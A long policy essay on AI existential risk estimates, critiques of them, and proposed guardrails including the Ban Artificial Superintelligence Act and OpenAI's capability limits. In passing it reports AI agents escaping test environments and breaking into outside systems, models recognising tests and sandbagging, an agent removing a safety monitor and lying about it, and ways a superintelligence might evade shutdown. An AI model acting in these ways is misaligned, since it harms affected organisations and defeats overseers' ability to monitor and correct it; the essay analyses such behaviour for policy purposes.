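An effective rule against an unlikely disaster can do much more good than a weak rule against a likely one. The p(doom) figures that made headlines in September 2026 fill in only the first column. Someone who is sure of the 5 per cent figure still needs some idea of what a particular law would do before deciding whether to support it. A law that increased the danger would have a negative number in the third column.

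The estimate of 400 million expected deaths also needs correcting, because the surveyed researchers' 5 per cent covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. If half of that probability belongs to futures in which everyone survives under the control of machines, expected deaths fall to 200 million, though those futures would also involve a loss of freedom that is hard to count in lives. But the estimate leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and some people think those lives are most of what extinction would destroy.

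### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price thinks public debate gives too little weight to unlikely disasters. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected to the warning, the engineers' own managers overruled it, and the seven people on board died. NASA's management said it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100.

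Price compares the risk from a technology that might kill everyone with the risk from airlines. If there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI. For 8 billion people, it amounts to an expected loss of 800 lives. By this standard, even an estimated risk of 0.01 per cent would be a thousand times too high. The comparison is loose, since the airline figure is a rate per flight and people take tens of millions of flights a year, but a stricter or looser limit would hardly change his point.

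Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in Nature, which told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and called such talk fearmongering. He argues that Nature could not have had the expertise to rule out the risk with the certainty that such a large danger requires, though he does not argue that the risk is real. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse, while criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. On existential risk, Price says, the heavier burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to set the worry aside.

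This is a good argument for paying attention, but it gives less support to any particular law. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a test before operating. The courtroom comparison also helps critics of guardrails, since courts demand strong proof because the state may take away someone's freedom. A ban on building certain machines also takes away a freedom, though a much smaller one. Very little evidence can be enough to justify funding research on AI risk, but prohibiting something requires more.

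### Where the probabilities come from

Price relies on experts to separate serious warnings from silly ones. Without experts, his principle would be open to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone describes a disaster so enormous that even a minuscule probability of it outweighs every other concern. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from minuscule.

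Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that those numbers mean much. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI with risks that experts can estimate. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. A p(doom) has neither such data nor a tested theory behind it.

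In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. These medians correspond to 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths.

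Track records can't show which group to trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain why with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. A judge would have to score about a hundred million predictions by one standard method, or about a trillion by another, to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the other forecaster score better. A forecaster could therefore enormously exaggerate the probability of rare disasters without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such figures, because governments owe those people a justification they could reasonably accept.

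Aryeh Englander replied in the comments at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. Declining to name a probability does not show that it is zero, and a government that does nothing is in effect treating the risk as too small to matter.

A comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests that p(doom) matters only for specific choices, so one way to make progress is to find the probability at which a choice would change. Suppose a government will pay up to $1 million to save one life in expectation. A $40 billion rule that removes one hundredth of the risk is then worth having if the risk is above 0.05 per cent. Legislators need not choose between estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, because both are above that threshold. But if the rule removes only one ten-thousandth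 of the risk, the threshold rises to 5 per cent and both estimates fall below it. The rule's effect may be the weakest number in the calculation, because there is even less evidence for it than for the risk.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but warns that an average misleads when the possibilities differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the true risk is 0.1 per cent and a one in ten chance that it is 20 per cent. The average is about 2.1 per cent, though the risk is probably much lower. The average is still the right figure for an expected loss, but the wide spread is a strong reason to spend money on finding out which case is real.

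### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a future in which no uncontrollable superintelligence appears. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for decades, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. The essay predicts that AI will also take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly and safety rules slow them further in fields such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no sudden moment when it starts improving itself. Dario Amodei's claim that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026 is compatible with that gradual growth, but also with the start of something more sudden.

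Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to give the systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from gaining that much power. They recommend auditing and monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and "least privilege", the security principle that a program gets only the access its task requires.

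They also doubt that anyone would put something like the paper clip machine in charge of anything important. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paper clips quickly would fail its early trials, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. But a capable system might behave well in trials and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can look inside a system and use other AI systems to catch it. Jacob Coxon reports that models now routinely recognise tests, which suggests that the problem is hard.

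Slow adoption gives less reassurance about controlling AI than about jobs. According to the essay, the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. No organisation had adopted them for that purpose or given them access to Hugging Face's systems. However, ordinary security staff ended the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence. The essay also leaves out military AI, where a system could have access to weapons from the start.

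The two authors call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk" because they think its true risk may be zero and research can help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. They contrast this with estimates of the chance of nuclear war, which mostly reflect events that nobody can know yet.

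A 2 per cent chance of either kind gives the same expected loss, but the distinction affects what to do first. If cheap research can settle the question in time, it makes sense to do it before imposing expensive restrictions. With YR4, astronomers could be sure that they would learn the answer before 2032. Nobody can promise that for AI, and a test on a weaker system may not show how a stronger one behaves.

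AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including the idea of setting aside a class of speculative risks and the claim that control is enough without alignment. New models have not yet settled the dispute. When interest in the normal-technology view rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people, AI as Normal Technology said that anyone persuaded by one product had probably misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, the more impressive models of 2026 do not refute the thesis.

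### Human weakness and chances to stop

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct objections that critics have made mostly in interviews and opinion pieces. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a side in the dispute, but the paper presents each argument as numbered premises so that readers can check the reasoning.

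The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the claim that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human limitations such as ignorance, recklessness and greed. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those weaknesses, which they have good reasons to do anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to devote much effort to scenarios of machine takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that dangerous AI always requires human failings. Several research groups could each act sensibly, without knowing of one another, and together produce something dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but if every possible mistake counts as frailty, the claim becomes true of all technological accidents and no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. Finding out which weaknesses matter most would still require studying the takeover scenarios.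 Swoboda and colleagues add that some weaknesses may be incurable. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt human judgement.

These replies refute the argument's conclusion about research. Even without them, the argument is weaker against guardrails, because OpenAI's failure to seal its test environment was an ordinary human mistake, and a rule requiring better seals would be worth having whether or not anyone had studied superintelligence.

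The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is relevant to the claim that later rules would come too late. Its supporters say that people will get several chances to intervene. They can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off if it misbehaves. The psychologist Steven Pinker's reply to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

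Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it exists. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. Some of this follows too easily from the definition, because if a superintelligence is better than people at almost everything, one can always assume it has foreseen whatever they might try. A real system would have particular strengths and weaknesses, and for some time it would still depend on people to run power stations and make chips. How long that dependence would last is uncertain, and a system able to plan would have reason to behave until it ended.

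Stopping before a dangerous system is built is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new abilities have often surprised developers and that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The companies' record has improved a little since then. OpenAI made temporary halts in 2026 and the companies' leaders have supported a slower pace, but none of these commitments is binding.

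The checkpoints argument therefore ends up close to the position it was meant to oppose, because companies can ignore the advice "Don't build one" unless a rule makes them follow it. Critics and supporters of guardrails can agree that people still have a choice but disagree about whether competing companies will make the right one without such a rule.

### Restrictions or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rules against superintelligence could make other dangers worse. They especially criticise nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences and bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, nonproliferation has the advantage that a few developers are easier to watch than thousands. But if the main danger is people using AI against one another, it could add to that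 danger by concentrating power and by making many people rely on one model, where a single flaw can expose them all.

They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, and societies responded mostly with better software and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on who could own a computer. For biological weapons, resilience means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

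The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic forecast but not their view of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI's unpredictable dangers make it abnormal and justify extraordinary government measures. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), calls a measure more extraordinary the more it has of three features: it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking through executive orders or emergency powers.

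Such measures are burdensome even when they work. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though inspectors could look for enriched uranium. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI has no equivalent material, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to keep tightening its controls. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

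Even so, the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency and auditing, consider pre-release testing a fairly mild intervention, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires. Their case against licences is strongest for misuse, where societies can suffer an attack, learn from it and repair the damage. They think the same defences would protect against misaligned systems. That holds for anything like the Hugging Face attack, but societies can't recover from a permanent loss, so their argument depends on the claim that no single failure would cause one.

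### Laws made in fear

A person could accept the whole argument about machines and still worry about what frightened governments would do. The emergency powers that New Humanist warns of could outlast the fear, because "panics fade, but laws linger". Some campaigners treat preventing extinction as what psychologists call a sacred value, a commitment that people will not weigh against its drawbacks. They could come to regard public consultation, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries. The magazine mentions a 2024 report that proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models. The investor Peter Thiel called this a blueprint for totalitarianism. Thiel invests in AI companies, but the report itself had warned that such a system could entrench authoritarian regimes.

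The worry is more than a century old. Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, recalls a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic war leads to a world government. Wells presents this government as a benign dictatorship that treats silence as consent. Malik thinks the story shows distrust of ordinary voters as much as fear of the bomb, and he sees similar awe and fear in current talk about AI.

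A calculation of expected loss can include this objection, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship is also an existential catastrophe. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a rule that lowers the risk of machine takeover from 5 to 4.95 per cent does more harm than good if it raises the risk of such a dictatorship by more than 0.05 percentage points. An annual safety audit is very unlikely to raise that risk so much, but a global agency that could inspect every large computer might, depending on who controlled it.

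The evidence that fear makes bad law comes mainly from historical analogies, and not all of them support that claim. Fear after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing led Senator Dianne Feinstein to introduce a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The ordinary lawmaking process narrowed the bill, and the version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

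That process takes time, which is a reason to begin before a catastrophe. Legislators who start early can hold hearings and write an expiry date into the law, which a parliament meeting the week after an AI system has killed thousands of people probably won't do. New Humanist recommends acting through laws that are transparent, proportionate and open to challenge. It credits the European Union's AI Act with clear rules but criticises it for having reviews without a hard expiry date.

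Calmly written rules for machines that don't exist yet can still be badly aimed. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends thinking ahead, but only about futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI. By that test, a rule about agents escaping from test environments is easier to justify in 2026 than a detailed safety standard for a superintelligence.

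### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread fear of superintelligence, has since made the best-known case that delay is dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which here is ordinary mortality. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, many of which a superintelligence might learn to prevent. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

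Bostrom's analysis is person-affecting, which here means that it considers only people already alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would give them 1,400. If it has a probability p of killing everyone, launching it gives each person an average of 1,400 × (1 − p) years, which exceeds 40 if p is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom's full models also allow for safety improving over time and for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. These factors strengthen the case for caution, but the models still often favour accepting a high risk of catastrophe.

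The simple sum would also justify killing 97 per cent of people alive today so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for just over 1,400 years, since the average comes out the same. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than average years of life. Many also want humanity to continue after them. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the analysis examines the person-affecting stance without claiming that it is correct. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was not reassured, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the push for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

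Delay can do real harm even in the view of someone who rejects Bostrom's stance. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, or 17,000 a day. At a 5 per cent risk, the rule that saves 4 million lives in expectation would be worth a delay of up to about 235 days. At a 0.01 per cent risk, it would be worth only about 11 hours. This calculation is the most favourable to the case against delay, because it assumes that the benefits would begin at once and that only a superintelligence could provide them. New treatments would still need trials, and less powerful AI may find some of them. Many rules would also cause little or no delay. On these assumptions, a two-week inspection would lead to 238,000 deaths, far fewer than the 4 million that the rule would prevent at a 5 per cent risk.

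For many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He therefore agrees with Bengio and Hinton that a slower stage may be necessary, but disagrees about when it should come. A late pause would need people who could tell when to begin it and had the authority to stop the companies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, makes a similar point about proposals to prepare the United States for automated AI research. He compares them to fitting a car with pedals and sensors, because they would make the industry better able to slow down or change course in a crisis. Even Bostrom's timetable would require some of this preparation before the superintelligence was ready.

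## Which guardrails are demanded, and which of them need the superintelligence premise

The rules that people call guardrails range from requiring an AI company to file a report after something goes wrong to laws under which its executives could spend 20 years in prison for building a prohibited AI system. Many campaigners want both, but the two can be justified on different grounds.

Only some demands depend on the superintelligence premise, the claim that companies may build a superintelligence and that people may then permanently lose control of it. One way to sort them is to imagine a legislator who is certain that superintelligence will never exist, but who has followed the news about break-ins by AI agents, deepfakes and lost jobs. A rule does not need the premise if she would still have good reason to vote for it. Otherwise, the rule may still be sensible for people who are less certain,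 but the case for it depends on how seriously they take superintelligence.

### Reports, audits and tests

An incident-reporting rule requires a developer to tell a public body, within a set time, when one of its systems has done something dangerous. In an independent audit, outsiders check whether the company's safeguards exist and work. Illinois SB 315 combines the two.

The legislator would find plenty of reasons for such rules in the events of 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists breaches by three companies' models. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and four other publicly available services. Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and entered three organisations' systems. One of Meta's models hacked another company because a badly configured test had left it with internet access.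 The cases are similar enough that a prompt report of one might have led the other companies to check their own tests.

Reporting is limited because a company can report only what it has noticed. According to a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach. Audits are weak where no agreed standard exists, because an auditor can then check only whether a company follows its own plan, and a company that follows an undemanding plan will pass.

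The European Union's AI Act adds duties that apply before any incident occurs. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, though a company can argue that its model is an exception. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble lists loss of control among the risks, along with major accidents, help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation. All of the duties could stay in place if loss of control were removed from that list.

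A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, would have the American government do the testing. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). CongressDocket's summary puts the bill's threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. The bill defines artificial superintelligence, but its list of "adverse AI incidents" also includes threats to critical infrastructure and serious damage to civil liberties or markets, which much weaker systems could cause.

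The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses similar issues but is not legally binding. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Its controls and audits apply to models that companies already have, so the imaginary legislator would mainly object that a signatory can ignore it.

### The means to slow down

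In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked for tools to slow development but did not say when to use them.

An agreed slowdown would need a quantity that governments could limit and inspectors could check. The usual candidate is the number of operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 10²⁵ operations. If 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, training would take about a month. A project of that size is hard to hide from inspectors who know where the chips are. But inspectors couldn't tell from the number of operations what the finished model can do, and a developer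 with better methods can get a more capable model from the same number.

Clark summarises a typology of strategies for the United States that puts these measures in separate categories. One strategy, preparedness, relies on voluntary commitments, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Another, a moratorium, requires "a verifiable global halt" above specified thresholds. The tools the letter asks for would help verify a moratorium without committing anyone to one.

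The letter warns that people could lose control of AI systems, and this could happen well below superintelligence. A large group of agents that could break into computers faster than security staff could respond would be enough. The legislator might therefore pay for the tools to slow AI development. She would be harder to persuade to use them, because a slowdown also delays useful products, and she might prefer the stronger defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The superintelligence premise matters more here than for audits, because the possibility of an irreversible loss is the best reason to have these tools ready before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

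### A prohibition with conditions

The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 would end only with broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Unlike a pause with an end date, it would continue by default, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence.

The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Estimates of the danger range from less than 0.01 per cent to more than 99 per cent, so a strict judge might wait for decades, and a conditional prohibition could be hard to distinguish from a permanent one. A lenient judge might accept a vote at a conference. Public support is similarly hard to judge, because the results of polls on halting AI vary widely with the wording.

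Someone certain that superintelligence will never exist has no reason to prohibit it. The statement's conditions would make no sense to her either, because scientists would have nothing to agree on. Yet politicians can use such a statement to support broader measures. In March 2026 a draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted it among the reasons for a moratorium on building AI data centres. These data centres would run chatbots and office software as well as train frontier models, so the bill would restrict far more than the signatories had asked for.

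### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The headlines focused on the ban, but Landes points out that the proposal contains three separate policies: a temporary pause, a new regulator and a permanent prohibition.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office on 3 September, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a "broad range" of areas, or if someone could easily modify it so that they would. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

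Either part is enough, so the ban covers more than its name suggests. A machine that did most office work as well as people, and never harmed anyone, would fall under the first part. A system that was very good at hacking but at nothing else could fall under the second. The first part is also broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since it includes systems that only equal humans. The Associated Press report on the introduced bill, in Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes systems superior to humans in most domains. These may be loose paraphrases, but a court would interpret each of the three wordings differently.

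The pause would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. According to Landes, it would apply to systems whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same threshold, but it requires companies above it to test their models and manage the risks rather than stop development. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that threshold.

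Once the pause ended, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Officials could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperable. They would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. This last duty makes sense only if the definition catches systems early, because a machine of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would act before officials could destroy it. The low bar in the first part could therefore work as a safety margin, though it looks like careless drafting.

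People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets connected with the violation. According to the summary, they could also face the "corporate death penalty", in which the state permanently dissolves the company.

Sanders's office presents the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI and Meta had said they would halt development they could not make safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. These commitments are a good argument for some binding rule about when to stop, but a promise to stop in dangerous conditions is not a promise never to build a superintelligence.

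### The speech and the bill's prospects

On 2 December Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a Senate speech. According to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, his greatest concern was what advanced AI might do to the future of the human race, and he relied on Hinton, Bengio and Hubinger for this because he is not an expert. But much of the speech did not depend on their warnings. He warned of threats to jobs, privacy, children and democracy. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he also said an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's healthcare system and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

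Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders compared AI to a restaurant, which he said the health department would shut down if it made its customers sick. Health inspectors usually let a restaurant reopen once the owner has fixed the problem. The comparison therefore supports inspecting AI companies and switching off a system that has broken into a hospital, but it gives little support to permanently banning superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Sanders used a different argument for the ban. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes him as saying that AI might turn out well without safeguards, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is close to Huw Price's argument about low-probability disasters, and it needs the superintelligence premise.

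Sanders also said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to restrict data centres. Landes gives lower figures, saying that about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot. Landes also reports that the voters mostly objected to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes are poor evidence that people want to ban superintelligence.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. But the Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Landes reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for all three of the bill's policies.

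The bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the next one starts in January. It could still fail even with a Democratic majority. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, took a milder approach in September, ordering officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

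### How a regulator would recognise a superintelligence

If the bill becomes law, officials assessing a new model under the first part of the definition would have to decide which humans to compare it with, since a system may write better than the average adult but worse than a good novelist. They would also have to decide which tasks count and how many make a "broad range".

Suppose the officials test the model against experienced professionals in ten fields, and it does better in six, equally well in two and worse in two. It matches or exceeds people in eight fields, so it is probably illegal under the sponsors' summary. It is better in six, which just satisfies "most domains". But it does not outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so most researchers would not call it a superintelligence. All three answers could change if the officials chose ten different fields.

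Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. A higher test score is usually evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. This matters less for the ban, because officials only need to decide whether a system is better than a person at some task, and they can do that by giving both the same test. It is a much bigger problem for any rule about how much better than people a machine may become.

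A model may also hide its abilities during testing. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or intentionally underperforming, among the risks it studies, and Jacob Coxon says that models now routinely recognise tests. A low score would then be weak evidence that a model is legal. The words "easily be modified" add to the difficulty, because a model that falls short on its own may succeed once someone gives it better tools or more time to reason. Officials would have to test the versions that a competent user could build as well as the one the company submitted.

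Nobody can safely run a direct test of the second part, whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials could test separately for the necessary skills, such as breaking into networks, copying itself to other computers and deceiving its operators, and test combinations of them in simulation. A system with none of these skills would clearly pass, but one with all of them might still be unable to disempower humanity, so officials would have to decide how many of the skills a system may have.

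Vague definitions are a particular problem in criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. To prove recklessness, prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant consciously ignored a serious risk, which is hard if experts disagree about whether the system met the definition.

The bill's licensing system would avoid much of this difficulty. The department could count a planned model's training operations, require tests at set points, and withhold authorisation when the results were worrying. It would then usually have to prove only that a company had gone ahead without permission, which is much easier than proving that something was a superintelligence. But most of the protection would then come from the licence, which the imaginary legislator could support.

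### OpenAI's proposal for a limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes two principles for common standards. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits can rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. The second is to require a company to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

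Unlike Bostrom's argument, the argument for the first principle doesn't assume misalignment. OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The people relying on such a system couldn't check whether its advice was good. They might keep the legal right to overrule it but never be able to state a reason for doing so.

Sanders and Casar would forbid systems at or just above the human level. OpenAI would allow companies to go beyond that level, up to a changing limit. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it offers no procedure for this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Altman called the proposal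 a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p). For example, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half the first time and one eighth the second has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time.

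Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure eight days earlier and published figures for the company's models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematics problems. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent, and OpenAI expects the next abilities to begin at about 50. Small changes in the number can evidently accompany large changes in ability, as Lewis would expect.

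Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers test on different data, and letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a limit and keep making its systems more powerful. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the published figures because they come from tests on OpenAI's internal code. Perplexity also compares a model with a text rather than with a person, so even if every company measured it the same way, it would not show how much smarter than people a model had become, which is what the first principle is supposed to limit.

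The second principle is much closer to being usable. OpenAI has found more capable models harder to monitor, so it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor them. Regulators could write such a rule without defining intelligence. The rule also addresses things that have already happened. The Vanguard USA reports that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

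OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly sets "High" and "Critical" levels for particular dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and requires safeguards at each. A company can apply these levels without knowing how a model compares with people overall, and the reasons for them would still hold if superintelligence never came.

### Sorting the demands

| Demand | Case for it if superintelligence never came | Reliance on the premise |
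|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and audits (Illinois SB 315) | Strong: AI systems at three companies have broken into outside systems | Very low |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Strong: cyberattacks, help with weapons, disinformation | Low |
| White House accord | Strong for its controls, though nothing enforces them | Low |
| Safeguards at each threshold (OpenAI's second principle) | Good: agents have already evaded monitoring | Low |
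| Tools for an agreed slowdown (*Pacing the Frontier*) | Fair: defences may fall behind hacking agents | Medium |
| Pause until a regulator exists (Sanders and Casar) | Arguable: depends on the damage from current and next models | High |
| Limit relative to people (OpenAI's first principle) | Weak | Very high |
| Prohibition until scientists and the public agree | Almost none | Nearly total |
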